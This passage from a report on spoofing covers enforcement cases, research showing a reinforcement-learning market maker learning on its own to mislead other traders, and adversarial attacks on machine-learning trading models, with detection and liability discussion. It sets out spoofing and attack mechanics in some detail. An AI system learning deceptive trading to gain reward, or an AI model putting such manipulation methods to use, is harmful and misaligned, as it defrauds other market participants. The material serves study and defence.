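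| 2 | Ten bids, 5,300 shares in total | Best bid rose from $61.57 to $61.87 | Sold 15,700 shares at an average of $61.85 |

The SEC puts the profit at about $2,884. Unlike the metals traders' false orders, Cerisano's were much smaller than his genuine trades. Small orders were enough because the gap between the best bid and offer was 46 cents, compared with about one cent during the day, so a modest order inside that gap became the new best price. Software that checks only for oversized false orders would have missed this episode even with both brokers' records.

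The SEC alleged that Cerisano "knew or was reckless in not knowing" that his trading was illegal, relying mainly on the broker's emails. Cerisano settled in August without admitting the allegations and agreed to give up $1,115,672 in profits and pay a penalty of $334,702, plus interest (SEC, 2026).

The CFTC's May 2026 case was smaller and involved older conduct. Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged 'spoofing' in Treasury futures market* (2026) reports that the head of an interest-rate trading desk at a global bank's New York office spoofed about 50 times between January and September 2019. He placed his false orders mainly in one Treasury bond future and his genuine orders in related futures and in Treasuries themselves. Almost seven years after the spoofing ended, he settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $200,000 and accepted a one-month trading ban.

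The CFTC's priorities have also changed. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the agency's enforcement slowed in 2025, and it merged its nine specialised task forces into two, one for complex fraud and one for retail fraud and general enforcement.

### Spoofing that an algorithm learns by itself

Everyone in these cases knew what they were doing. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas ask whether a trading algorithm could learn to spoof without being told to. They study a market maker that leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm, a program that finds from experience or simulation which actions earn the most reward over time.

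The reward at each step is

change in wealth − α × (inventory)²

Wealth is cash plus the value of the shares held at the mid price. Inventory is the number of shares the market maker owns, or owes if the number is negative. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty for holding a position, which could lose money if the price moves. The penalty grows with the square of the inventory, so it is four times as large for two shares as for one. The formula does not refer to other traders or to misleading them.

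At each step the algorithm observes its inventory and whether the order book is buy-heavy (imbalance above one third), sell-heavy (below minus one third) or neutral. It can then bid or offer one share at the best price, place a large bid or offer there, trade immediately at the other side's price, or do nothing. It cancels any order that doesn't trade before the next step.

A large bid makes the book buy-heavy, which changes how quickly other orders trade. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured this on Nasdaq in April 2023. These are their figures for Apple shares:

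| State of the book | Chance that a bid trades within one second | Chance that an offer trades within one second |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| Neutral | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| Buy-heavy | 11.8% | 19.1% |

A two-second example shows how the reward can favour manipulation. Suppose the algorithm owns one share and the book is neutral. It could offer the share in both seconds, stopping if the first offer trades. Or it could place a large bid in the first second, making the book buy-heavy, and then offer one share in the second. Each fill earns half the gap between the best bid and offer, and a fill on the large bid is assumed to add one share. Ignoring price changes, the two plans compare as follows:

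| Plan | Expected earnings | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, then offer again | 0.24 half-gaps | 1.63 α |
| Large bid, then offer | 0.34 half-gaps | 2.65 α |

The plan with the large bid earns more but carries more risk. It gives the better total when α is less than about a tenth of the half-gap, or roughly 0.05 cents if the gap is one cent. An algorithm that tries both plans often enough will settle on the large bid, although its designer only asked it to make money without holding too many shares.

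Cartea and colleagues prove a similar result for the full model, which runs indefinitely. Some values of α produce manipulation if offers are more likely to trade than bids when the book is buy-heavy, and bids are more likely to trade than offers when it is sell-heavy. The table shows that Apple met both conditions. Amazon and Intel also met them, whether the researchers used steps of half a second, one second or five seconds.

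Manipulation occurs when the penalty α is between two extremes. An algorithm with a very high penalty sells its unwanted shares immediately, and one with almost no penalty has little reason to sell them quickly. Cartea and colleagues find that manipulation becomes more frequent as the market maker grows more tolerant of holding inventory.

Their model also contains a form of manipulation that differs from ordinary spoofing. In ordinary spoofing, the algorithm does better if its large bid does not trade, because the penalties on the extra share would exceed what it earned. In the other form, the algorithm does better if the bid trades, because it can quickly resell the share while the book is still buy-heavy. In the two-second example, this is true whenever the large bid is worth placing. Both forms mislead other traders, but only the first resembles placing an order in the hope that it won't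 trade.

One such algorithm can also learn to profit from another's manipulation. Cartea and colleagues trained two together on Amazon data, in half-second steps, with both starting from the same inventory. Over 50 steps, one began about 15 manipulative sequences on average. The other began only about one, because it had learned to take advantage of the first one's large orders. An investigator might find nothing suspicious in the second algorithm's orders, though it also profited from the manipulation.

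### What would prevent it

If the gap between the best bid and offer is zero, the algorithm never learns to manipulate the book. An order that waits in the book then gets no better price than one that trades immediately, so a large bid adds risk without reward. The two-second example shows the same result, since the earnings shrink with the gap while the penalties do not. In real markets the gap cannot reach zero, because market makers need some gap to cover their risks, but a narrower gap reduces the range of α that leads to manipulation. The model therefore implies that manipulation is more likely where the gap is wide, as it is in the thinly traded securities and quiet hours that Wang and Cerisano chose.

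Manipulation also becomes pointless if a large order does not change how other traders behave. Cartea and colleagues first assume that a large bid always makes the book buy-heavy, then show that their result still holds if this is only usually true. But the other traders in their model never become wary. In a real market, some firms would learn to discount large orders that keep disappearing, as Citadel and CGT Analytics tried to do.

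The result is a proof about a model fitted to market data, and no algorithm in the study traded on Nasdaq. The designer gives the algorithm a list of possible actions that includes a large order, which it will cancel within seconds unless someone trades with it. Every other order on the list is for a single share, so a regulator could reasonably ask why the designer included the large one. Removing it would prevent manipulation in this model, though real market makers often have good reasons to display large orders.

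### Who answers for a learned strategy

Most of the evidence that convicted the metals traders, such as their chats with colleagues and their coaching of others before a compliance review, would be missing in a case involving a learning algorithm. Investigators would have the order records, the reward formula and whatever the firm wrote down while building and testing the program.

One answer is to look at what the designer knew. If engineers saw the sequences during testing and released the program anyway, prosecutors could argue that they had adopted the strategy as their own, much as Coscia did when he commissioned his. But courts measure intent at the moment a trader places an order, and by then the engineers may not be watching. Knowing that a program might spoof also falls short of intending it to. And a rule based only on knowledge would reward firms for not looking closely at what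 their programs do.

A recklessness standard would cover some of those firms. The SEC can rely on recklessness in fraud cases involving shares, as it did in Cerisano's case, and a firm that left an algorithm running after a broker's warning would be in a similar position. The futures ban requires more than recklessness, so the same firm could avoid liability under it unless Congress changed the statute. Even for shares, the SEC would have to show that the risk was obvious. Since Cartea and colleagues published their results, firms have found it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen learned spoofing, but a court might still expect a more specific warning than an academic paper.

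Enforcing a duty to test and supervise algorithms avoids most questions about state of mind. Cartea and colleagues point out that EU technical standards already require firms to test that their algorithms do not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. In the United States, FINRA requires people who develop share-trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which subjects them to FINRA and SEC rules. The JPMorgan settlement shows that regulators can penalise poor supervision heavily, at least when it accompanies intentional spoofing.

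Many firms test a strategy by replaying recorded market data. The traders in a recording cannot react to the new algorithm's orders, so a replay would not show whether its large bids mislead anyone. A useful test needs a simulated market in which other traders respond, and a count of how often the algorithm places a large order on one side just before a smaller one on the other. Regulators must also be willing to act on failures. In 2025 the CFTC's staff said they would refer supervision problems to its enforcement division only if the problems were material, for example because the weaknesses were especially serious or prolonged, or because managers had knowingly misbehaved.

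An effects test removes intent from the definition. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation takes this approach, much like the British law applied to Swift Trade, and has a similar exception for legitimate reasons and accepted market practice. Such a test would cover the learned strategy whether or not the algorithm gained from having its large orders filled. It could also cover orders that expire automatically, which Cartea and colleagues think the American focus on cancellation may miss.

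Its weakness is that honest orders can mislead too. A market maker that shows a large bid and withdraws it when news arrives also leaves other traders with a false impression. The exception for legitimate reasons is meant to protect such firms, but it is hard to apply to a learned strategy, which places orders only because similar ones earned a high reward. A firm would probably have to show that the order made commercial sense without the reactions it provoked. That test seems fair for fining a company but much harder to justify for sending someone to prison, and criminal cases will probably still require proof of a person's intent.

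Investigators could come close to that kind of proof for some learning algorithms. Cartea and colleagues calculate their algorithm's expected earnings if a large order trades and if it does not. An investigator with access to a firm's program might make the same comparison for each suspicious order to find out whether a fill would have helped or hurt the algorithm. With Smith, colleagues could only infer from his temper whether a fill was good or bad for him. The calculation would identify orders that the algorithm was better off not trading, but it would miss those that misled other traders just as badly and would have benefited the algorithm if they had traded.

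## Attacks on machine-learning trading models in research, 2020 and 2021

The market maker that Cartea and colleagues studied learned to mislead other traders as a by-product of seeking profit. In four earlier papers, from 2020 and 2021, other researchers tried to mislead trading models. In all four, they used methods from research on image classifiers to attack small models or simulated traders, not the systems of real trading firms.

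In two of the four papers, the attacker places orders. Goldblum and colleagues (2020, revised 2021) added orders to recorded order books, and Miot (2021) built a simulated market for the attacker to trade in, described in *Adversarial trading*. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) and *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021), the attacker sends no orders and instead tampers with data on its way to the victim. This tampering is not adversarial order flow, and an exchange would find no trace of it in its order records.

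| Work | What the attacker does | Victim | Do other traders react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Places orders | Price-forecasting models | No |
| Miot | Places orders | A market maker with fixed rules | Yes, by fixed rules |
| Faghan and colleagues | Delays or alters data | Traders that learned from rewards | No |
| Nehemya and colleagues | Alters data | Price-forecasting models | No |

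### The price the models read

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. For each stock they trained their models on 16 trading days and tested them on four later ones, using only the first hour of each day, when trading is busiest. They took a snapshot of the book every hundredth of a second and reduced it to a single number, the size-weighted average price:

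average = Σ (price × shares) / Σ shares

The sums cover the ten best bid prices and the ten best offer prices. A model receives one minute of these averages (6,000 numbers) and predicts whether the average will be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later. The researchers set the boundaries so that "about the same" was correct a third of the time. A random guess is right 33.33% of the time.

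In the earlier layering example, the book held 500 shares at each of four prices on both sides, for an average price of $100.005. The 9,000 false offers raise the average to about $100.022. Adding offers lowers order-book imbalance but raises this average, because the new shares are offered at high prices. A model whose only input is the average has to learn from past data what usually follows such a rise.

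The researchers trained three kinds of model. The linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The feed-forward network passes the inputs through four layers of 8,000 units each, and the recurrent network processes the minute of data in time order. They chose these models for simplicity, not to compete with what trading firms use. Accuracy on the test days was between 34% and 37%. Goldblum and colleagues say that even profitable forecasting models typically beat a simple baseline by only a few percentage points, but they did not test whether their own models could make money.

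### How the attack chooses its orders

The attacker can add whole shares at any of the 20 prices in any of the 6,000 snapshots, a total of 120,000 places. Because orders stay in the book, the researchers wrote a simulator to work out the model's resulting input. The simulator copies each added order into every later snapshot that includes its price, until the historical record shows any trade at that price. It then treats the order as filled and removes it.

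On a real exchange, a new order usually waits behind earlier ones at the same price and may not trade for some time. The simulator probably understates the attack in this respect, because it removes the attacker's orders from the book too early.

The attacker's problem is a version of the standard formula for adversarial examples:

maximise L(f(average(x + δ)), y), with capital(a) ≤ $100,000

Here x is the recorded order book, a is the list of added orders, and δ is what remains of them in each snapshot. The model is f, the correct answer is y, and L again measures how wrong the model is. The capital is the money the attacker would need if every order traded. The attack program calculates which orders would increase L fastest, enlarges them, and repeats this up to 200 times. It rounds the orders to whole shares and stops when the model gives a wrong answer or the orders exceed the limit.

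### Results for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia

For comparison, the researchers also inserted random orders worth more than $2 million. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the chosen orders and the random ones. The last two columns describe the chosen orders that succeeded.

| Stock | Model | Accuracy | Random orders | Chosen orders | Capital needed | Share of displayed size |
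|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford | Feed-forward | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford | Recurrent | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric | Feed-forward | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | Recurrent | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
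| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia | Feed-forward | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia | Recurrent | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

The feed-forward network for Ford was right 36.56% of the time before the attack and about 7% after it. The attacker needed roughly $24,000, enough to buy about 2,700 Ford shares at the time.

The 29-point fall in accuracy measures how easily the attacker can change the model's answers, rather than how much forecasting skill it lost. The network was only about three points more accurate than random guessing. A model that guessed at random would be right a third of the time, and an attacker who could change every correct guess would lower its accuracy by 33 points. The attack also stops at once where the model is already wrong, so it can never raise the accuracy.

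By the same reasoning, the researchers understate the harm from random orders when they write that such orders barely impair the models. The Ford network lost 3.44 points and fell to 33.12%, no better than guessing. The comparison still shows that careful placement matters, because the random orders needed at least 80 times as much capital as the chosen ones.

Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, so the $100,000 limit covered about 550 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. The attack calculates fine adjustments and rounds them to whole shares, but each extra Nvidia share changed the average too much for precise adjustments. Goldblum and colleagues think forecasts for expensive, less heavily traded shares may be more robust, at least when a model reads this average. The result may also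 reflect the attack method, since a search that used whole shares from the start might do better.

### One sequence of orders for any minute

Goldblum and colleagues accept that nobody could carry out this attack. The attacker would have to know the correct answer, see the whole minute before placing the first order, and have a copy of the victim's model.

They therefore tried universal perturbations, in which the attacker computes one sequence of orders in advance and can use it in any minute. The sequence specifies how many shares to add, when, and how many price levels from the best price. The attacker also chooses which prediction to induce, such as "lower", and doesn't need to know the future. The researchers adjusted the sequence on thousands of past minutes, penalizing orders that were large relative to the book. They then applied it to later days and to models they had not used to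 compute it.

These are the results for Ford. Each percentage is the share of eligible inputs for which the model switched to the attacker's chosen answer. An input is eligible if the model originally classified it correctly and the attacker wanted a different answer.

| Model attacked | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.90% |
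| Feed-forward | 23.75% | 36.10% |
| Recurrent | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The added orders made up about 1% of the displayed size. The recurrent network had held up best against the first attack but did worst against this one, even though neither sequence was computed on it. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that the first attack failed against the recurrent network because it follows the slope of L, which was small for that network. A defender who tested only the first attack would have judged the recurrent network the safest of the three.

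The 40.46% success rate applies to a minority of minutes. If the recurrent network's correct answers were spread evenly over the three classes, about 24% of all inputs were eligible, and the attack succeeded on roughly 10% of all inputs. The attack may also have changed some wrong answers to the one the attacker wanted. Such changes would be just as useful to an attacker, but this measure does not count them.

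### Why the orders resembled spoofing

Goldblum and colleagues illustrate one example of the first attack, in which the added orders are concentrated far from the best prices, much as in layering. They describe this as an algorithm independently discovering a strategy that people already used.

The formula for the average explains much of the resemblance. Adding q shares at price p to a book of S shares changes the average by

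q × (p − average) / (S + q)

A share's effect on the average grows with the distance between its price p and the average. In a balanced book with a one-cent gap, the best offer is half a cent above the average and the tenth offer is nine and a half cents above it, so a share at the tenth price has 19 times the effect. Like a human spoofer, the attack program has a reason to avoid fills, since a filled order disappears from the simulator. But it would favour distant prices anyway, because orders there have more effect on the average that the target model uses. It might have chosen different prices against a model that gave most weight to the best prices.

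The universal sequences look less like ordinary layering. To make a model predict a fall, the attacker adds offers, then bids, then more offers. Goldblum and colleagues give two explanations, that the orders imitate downward momentum and that they push the average to a temporary extreme from which the model predicts a return. The second fits the formula better, because the final offers push the average up, so a model that predicts a return would predict a fall.

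In the universal attack, the attacker can only add shares during the minute, not withdraw them. Whether the orders were spoofing under American law would depend on what the attacker meant to do with them afterwards. The orders would be far too small to trigger the simple alert rule described earlier.

### What recorded data leaves out

As in any replay of recorded data, nobody could respond to the added orders. In a real market, other traders could react, and within a minute the order book could look quite different from the one the attacker prepared for.

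Market reactions to the added orders could help or hurt the attack. The researchers mark a prediction as wrong by comparing it with what happened in 2019, when those orders did not exist, but new orders move prices. If the attacker's orders made a model predict a fall, and enough other traders then sold, the prediction would come true and the model's accuracy would not reveal the manipulation.

Nehemya and colleagues argue that the method works only for stocks with low trading volume, because the order book can change completely before the attacker has finished. The Nvidia result is evidence against this, since Nvidia had the lowest volume of the three stocks and was the hardest to attack. Computing the orders in advance also removes some of the delay. But tests on recorded data cannot show whether the attack would be fast enough, because the simulator adds every order at exactly the planned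 moment.

The experiment also did not measure profit, since the attacker had no genuine order to gain from and the victim only made predictions. The attacker's average cost was less than a dollar before fees, because few of the orders traded within the minute and prices rose about as often as they fell. To profit, a real attacker would need to know how the victim trades on its forecasts and have an order at the front of the queue when it does, a problem Coscia and Oystacher had solved without machine learning.

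### Altering the data instead of the market

Nehemya and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the price data a trading program receives, either by intercepting it or by acting as the broker that supplies it or hacking that broker. They attacked three neural networks that used 25 minutes of prices and volumes to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The networks' predictions were correct about two-thirds of the time.

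The researchers computed one small alteration for each stock and network, using 120 samples from three days in January 2018, and applied it to data from the following six weeks. It changed prices by about 0.02%, or roughly four cents on shares that cost $141 on average. The alteration led the networks to predict a rise for more than 92% of inputs on average, although half of the inputs came before a fall. Random changes of the same size shifted this figure by no more than two percentage points. The attack was least effective in the week of early February 2018, when the market dropped sharply several times.

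An alteration computed on one network worked almost equally well on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% for IBM and Apple. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the networks using the same code to prepare the data. The result is therefore weak evidence about firms that write their own software, but a useful warning to people who download the same open-source trading program.

The researchers also tested several defences, unrealistically assuming that the defender already knew the alteration. A simple detector that compared new data with known examples failed to find the altered inputs. A neural network found more of them but raised many false alarms. The researchers then retrained a victim model on a mixture of normal and altered data. When 40% of the mixture was altered, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to around 70%, but the model's accuracy on normal data also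 fell, from almost 70% to a little under 60%.

Their last suggestion was to buy data from several brokers and discard anything that does not match. This costs money, and untampered feeds sometimes differ because of errors or delays, but it addresses the attack directly. It would not help against adversarial order flow, because those orders are in the book and appear in every untampered feed.

Faghan and colleagues also attacked the data, but the two models they targeted chose trades as well as making predictions. Both were deep Q-networks, which learn from rewards how valuable each possible action is and choose the best one. The simpler model could buy one Russian share, sell it or wait. The other used TensorTrade, an open-source trading framework, and chose among 181 actions with a portfolio of dollars and bitcoin. The attacker knew everything about both networks and changed only the most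 recent observation.

The best method altered the simpler trader's decision in 66% of attempts when the attacker interfered at every step. The same method failed in 236 of 242 attempts to make the TensorTrade trader switch between buying, selling and waiting, and a second method failed in 240 of 246. The researchers never got the TensorTrade trader to take a particular action they had chosen from the 181. Yet in their tables, the trader took the intended type of action in 243 of 249 attempts with the second method. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier failures unless the trader was often going to take that type of action anyway.

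Faghan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attacks reduced the rewards of both traders. They also find that delaying the data by a single step, which requires no knowledge of the victim's model, was harmful. To show that someone could interfere with a data feed, they cite a 2018 security review in which 64% of the trading applications examined sent login or trading data unencrypted.

### An attacker that trades in a simulated market

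Miot's attacker has to trade with others and bear the consequences. The simulated market contains one market maker and 40 investors, half of whom only buy and half of whom only sell. The market maker compares the total volume of bids and offers in the book. If bids exceed offers, it raises both of its prices by 10%, and if offers exceed bids, it lowers them by 10%. Because the size of the difference does not matter, a very small order can move the market maker's prices a long way when the book is nearly balanced, a flaw much like the one in Timber Hill's program.

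The attacker does not know this rule and sees only an anonymous order book, so it uses a transfer attack. It trains its own model to predict the next price move and calculates which changes in the displayed quantities would mislead that model. It then places one-unit orders at the corresponding prices, while the busiest prices in the book hold 16 to 19 units on average. The attacker cannot remove other people's bids, so where a smaller bid quantity would mislead the model, it places an offer instead.

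Miot ran a million rounds of trading with the attacker, a million with a trader who placed similar orders at random, and a million with neither. With the attacker, the market maker's median profit fell to 92% of its normal level and its mean profit to 67%. With the random trader, the median fell to 95% and the mean to 71%. Most of the damage therefore came from another trader scattering small orders through the book, and calculating where to put them added only three or four percentage points.

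The attacker lost about 50,000 units of money per simulation on average, while the average investor's loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000. In effect, the attack helped investors at the market maker's expense. Miot says making the attacker profitable would need more work, and presents the result only as evidence that adversarial orders can hurt someone in a functioning market. The result supports that claim, though the victim was unusually easy to mislead.

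### A weakness in how models store the order book

Some models are so fragile that an attacker doesn't need to calculate which orders would mislead them. Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, took recorded data from five Helsinki stocks and added minimum-size orders at empty prices behind the best bid and offer. These orders left the mid price unchanged and added almost nothing to supply or demand, but they cut the accuracy of DeepLOB, a well-known neural network for order books, from 77.30% to 51.35%.

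The cause was the way the network receives its data. Most such models get a list of the best price, the second-best price and so on, which skips prices with no orders. Suppose there are offers at $10.02, $10.04 and $10.05. If someone offers one share at $10.03, that becomes the second entry, everything behind it moves down one place, and the last entry drops off the list. An order for one share therefore changes nearly all the data the network receives about that side of the book.

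Wu and colleagues replaced the list with a grid that has a fixed place for every price near the middle of the book, including empty ones. One extra share changes one number on the grid by one. A different network that used a cumulative version of the grid scored 78.81% without the added orders and 78.80% with them. DeepLOB could not use the grid, but a simpler recurrent network could use either the list or the grid. When the orders were added, its score fell from 70.74% to 57.79% with the list and stayed at about 77.5% with the cumulative grid.

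The grid made the models both more accurate and more robust, whereas Nehemya and colleagues' victim model lost accuracy when they retrained it. Sensitivity to one-share orders was a mistake, like Timber Hill's, so correcting it did not require a loss of accuracy. But Wu and colleagues tested only one fixed pattern of tiny orders. An attacker who knew about the grid could search for a different pattern, and larger orders would still change the model's input, as they must if the model is to learn anything from displayed volume.

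### Later tests of order-book models

No one appears to have published a replication of Goldblum and colleagues' attack using a current order-book model. In the closest recent test, *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (2026), Linna, Baltakys and colleagues inserted artificial messages into Nasdaq data from February 2026 and measured how the forecast of a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, changed. The transformer is considerably better at forecasting than the models of 2020, with an average accuracy of 47.2% across three classes.

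Orders that stayed in the book shifted the model's forecast, and larger orders generally shifted it more. Orders that were placed and then deleted had much less effect, and almost none at the second-best price. The researchers took the forecast after the deletion, but a spoofer needs the victim to react while the order is still in the book, so the result for lasting orders is the relevant one for spoofing. Fabre and Challet likewise found that inserting a large hypothetical order changed their network's forecast. Neither group searched for the most harmful orders, so their tests don't show how far an attacker could push a forecast.

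Later researchers have also let the attacker trade, as Miot did. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) describes an attacker that learned to reduce other programs' returns by trading in the same simulated market. Miot's attacker lost money trading this way, but a real attacker might accept such losses to damage a competitor, or recover them through a position in another market, as Avalon did with options.

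Measuring an attack's damage in money also requires a profitable trading system to attack. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov have published an open-source framework for testing the security of trading systems. The system they built with it forecasts next-day prices for 38 stocks and earned 25% in a two-year simulation, according to a poster from the University of Liechtenstein (2026). Researchers can use it to measure how much money an attack costs the system's owner, which they could not do with the models of 2020. But because the system trades on daily prices, they would not learn much from it about attacks that last a minute or less.

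Simulated markets with more realistic traders would be better for testing such attacks. Researchers now train neural networks on real order messages and connect them to a program that matches orders as an exchange does, so that the simulated traders react to a newcomer's orders. These simulators also have weaknesses. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, a 2023 paper, the attacker kept a single order at the best price on one side of the book. The simulator set the price of each new order relative to the best price, so a lower offer from the attacker lowered all the offers that followed. An attack that succeeds in such a market may have exploited a flaw in the simulator and might fail against real traders.

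Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, made a simulator of this kind more realistic. "Adversarial" here means that they trained the simulator against a second network that tried to distinguish its messages from real ones, not that they attacked a trading model. The simulator's error grew 3.1-fold over 500 messages before this training and 2.3-fold after it. At the average message rate for Google, the stock they used, 500 messages cover about two seconds of trading. That is long enough to replay one of Coscia's spoofs but too short for a universal attack like the one on Ford, which lasts a full minute.

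## How order-book manipulation differs from altering pixels

Mądry and colleagues' formula for altered images also describes a spoofed order book, since in both cases an attacker looks for the change that does a model the most harm. But placing false orders involves making offers to other people, whereas altering a photograph only involves editing a file. This difference affects what an attack costs, what traces it leaves and who can notice it.

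### A false order can trade

Unlike someone who alters pixels, an attacker who places orders must honor any that other traders accept, so the attack has an ongoing cost that depends on how many of the orders trade.

In the first worked spoof, a trader gained $5 by displaying 4,500 false shares. Suppose that each false share that trades now loses two cents instead of one, because a buyer large enough to reach those shares tends to push the price up further. If f is the expected share of the false order that trades, the expected profit is

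$5 − f × 4,500 × $0.02 = $5 − $90 × f

The profit reaches zero when f is 5/90, or about 5.6%, which is one complete fill in every 18 attempts. If the false offers led the victim to sell only half the time, the break-even rate would drop to 2.8%.

The spoofers in the court cases stayed far below these limits. Coscia's large orders traded at two rates, the higher of which was 0.5%. At that rate, the expected loss in this example is 45 cents.

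Fabre and Challet list three choices a spoofer must make: how far from the best price to place the false orders, how large to make them, and how long to leave them. Each choice affects both how much the orders influence the price and how likely they are to be filled. Surveillance software can look for the usual precautions against fills, such as distant prices and quick cancellations. An image attacker has no fills to avoid and so leaves no comparable trace.

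### Money, ticks and queues

In the usual image attack, the attacker can raise or lower every pixel's value by a small amount. An order-book attacker can add shares but cannot remove anyone else's, must use whole shares and whole ticks, and needs money or credit behind every order. These rules exclude many of the changes an optimiser would otherwise produce. Miot's attacker trains a model with 80 inputs and works out which way to push each one, but has to ignore the results for the 40 that are prices. In the tests by Goldblum and colleagues, the need to use whole shares was probably enough to protect the Nvidia models from most attacks.

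Queue position has no equivalent in an image. On an exchange that fills the earliest order first, a trader who doesn't want a false order filled does best to keep it at the back of the queue, behind other people's orders. An honest trader who wants a fill has little reason to repeatedly give up a place near the front, so an exchange can treat doing so as evidence of manipulation.

### Acting before the input is complete

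A person altering a photograph has the complete image and can try thousands of versions in private, then release only the one that works. A trading model's input is still arriving while the attacker acts, so the attacker must place the first order without knowing what other traders will do in the next second. The exchange also records every live trial.

Human spoofers deal with this by waiting for a suitable moment and cancelling if the market turns against them. Goldblum and colleagues instead computed one sequence of orders that could be used in any minute. Both methods encourage repetition, which helps surveillance. If someone used the same universal sequence every day, software could search for its sizes, timing and distances from the best price. But the attacker could compute many different sequences, so searching for one exact pattern would not work for long.

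### Conspicuous orders, hidden intent

Image attackers usually keep their changes small so that nobody notices them. A spoofer needs other traders to notice the false orders and hides only the plan to cancel them. A false offer for 3,000 shares and an honest one produce identical messages, so investigators can't tell them apart by examining a single order. They have to look at what else the trader did before and afterwards.

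An exchange can use account identifiers to compare an order with months of the same trader's activity, while an altered image may come with no information about who made it.

The owner of a trading model cannot make that comparison using the public feed. The owner of an image classifier is often the only party that sees every picture people submit, and so is the natural party to look for attacks. With a trading model, the exchange or regulator is better placed to see them, and the owner may never learn why the model lost money.

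False orders also reach every trader at once, and the attacker cannot control who responds. Some traders may buy the shares offered in the false orders. Others may copy the victim, which strengthens the attack, or trade against the victim's mispriced order before the attacker does. This complicates investigations because the person who profits most from a model's mistake may be a bystander.

### A forecast with no fixed right answer

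A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after someone has altered it, so a classifier that labels it a gibbon is wrong. A price forecast has no such fixed answer. If false offers lead a model to predict a fall, and enough programs sell in response, the price does fall and the forecast is correct. Checking the model's accuracy may therefore not reveal the attack.

The lack of a fixed answer also weakens a standard defence, training a model on altered inputs paired with the correct answers. An altered image has the same correct answer as the original, but nobody knows how the price would have moved after orders were added to a book without rerunning the market in a simulation. For the same reason, investigators can only estimate how much a real spoof moved the price.

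### Why a trader who expects spoofing can still be fooled

Williams and Skrzypacz (2021), in *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, use a small model to show that spoofing can keep working even when everyone knows about it. In the model, an asset is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Some traders know which, and the rest buy or sell for other reasons. Competition forces a market maker to price the asset at its expected value, given the orders it has seen. Honest traders sometimes cancel orders because their needs change. A few traders can place two orders in a row, and the market maker cannot tell that both come from the same trader.

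Suppose half of all traders are informed. A trader who simply buys pays 0.5, the average of two equally likely cases. If the buyer is informed, the asset is worth 1, and if not, the purchase reveals nothing and the asset is worth 0 on average.

Now the buyer first places a sell order, cancels it, and then buys. The market maker sees a cancelled sale followed by a purchase, which has two possible explanations. If one spoofer placed both orders, the asset is worth 0.5 on average, as before. If two honest traders placed them, the orders point in opposite directions, the evidence cancels out, and the asset is worth 0 on average. The buyer therefore pays

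0.5 × (probability that one trader placed both orders)

If spoofers account for 60% of such sequences, the price is 0.30 and the spoofer saves 0.20, even though the market maker knows exactly how common spoofing is and has made no mistake. Charging 0.50 would be too much on average across all these buyers, and a competitor would undercut the market maker.

Spoofing works only because some traders cancel orders for innocent reasons. If nobody did, the market maker would ignore cancelled orders and spoofing would earn nothing. Williams and Skrzypacz conclude that high-frequency traders attract spoofing by cancelling so often, even if they never spoof themselves.

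Spoofing also becomes less profitable as more traders do it. If spoofers accounted for 90% of the sequences, the price would be 0.45 and the saving only 0.05. In the model, traders take up spoofing until the saving equals the expected penalty, so fines reduce spoofing in a way that warnings to the market do not.

Williams and Skrzypacz predict that spoofing is most common in markets with an intermediate share of informed traders. When few traders are informed, the market maker hardly reacts to orders, and when almost all are, honest traders rarely place opposite orders in succession, so a reversal looks suspicious. Spoofing also makes trading more expensive for others. In one numerical example, the gap between traders' average buying and selling prices is 1.19 with spoofing and 1.08 without it.

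An exchange that sees account identifiers can tell whether orders come from one trader or two, but the market maker in this model cannot. Telling them apart becomes difficult again when a trader splits the orders between markets. In an extension of the model, traders spoof one asset and trade another whose value is correlated with it. The false order moves the second asset's price less, so weaker enforcement is enough to deter them. Williams and Skrzypacz therefore recommend that a regulator with enough resources eliminate spoofing across markets and use the rest against spoofing within them.

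In the model, nobody can fill the spoofer's false order, so the model omits the first difference between orders and pixels. It explains why informed and careful traders can still be deceived, but it can't be used to estimate how often spoofing would be profitable if some false orders were filled.

### Learning traders in a simulated market

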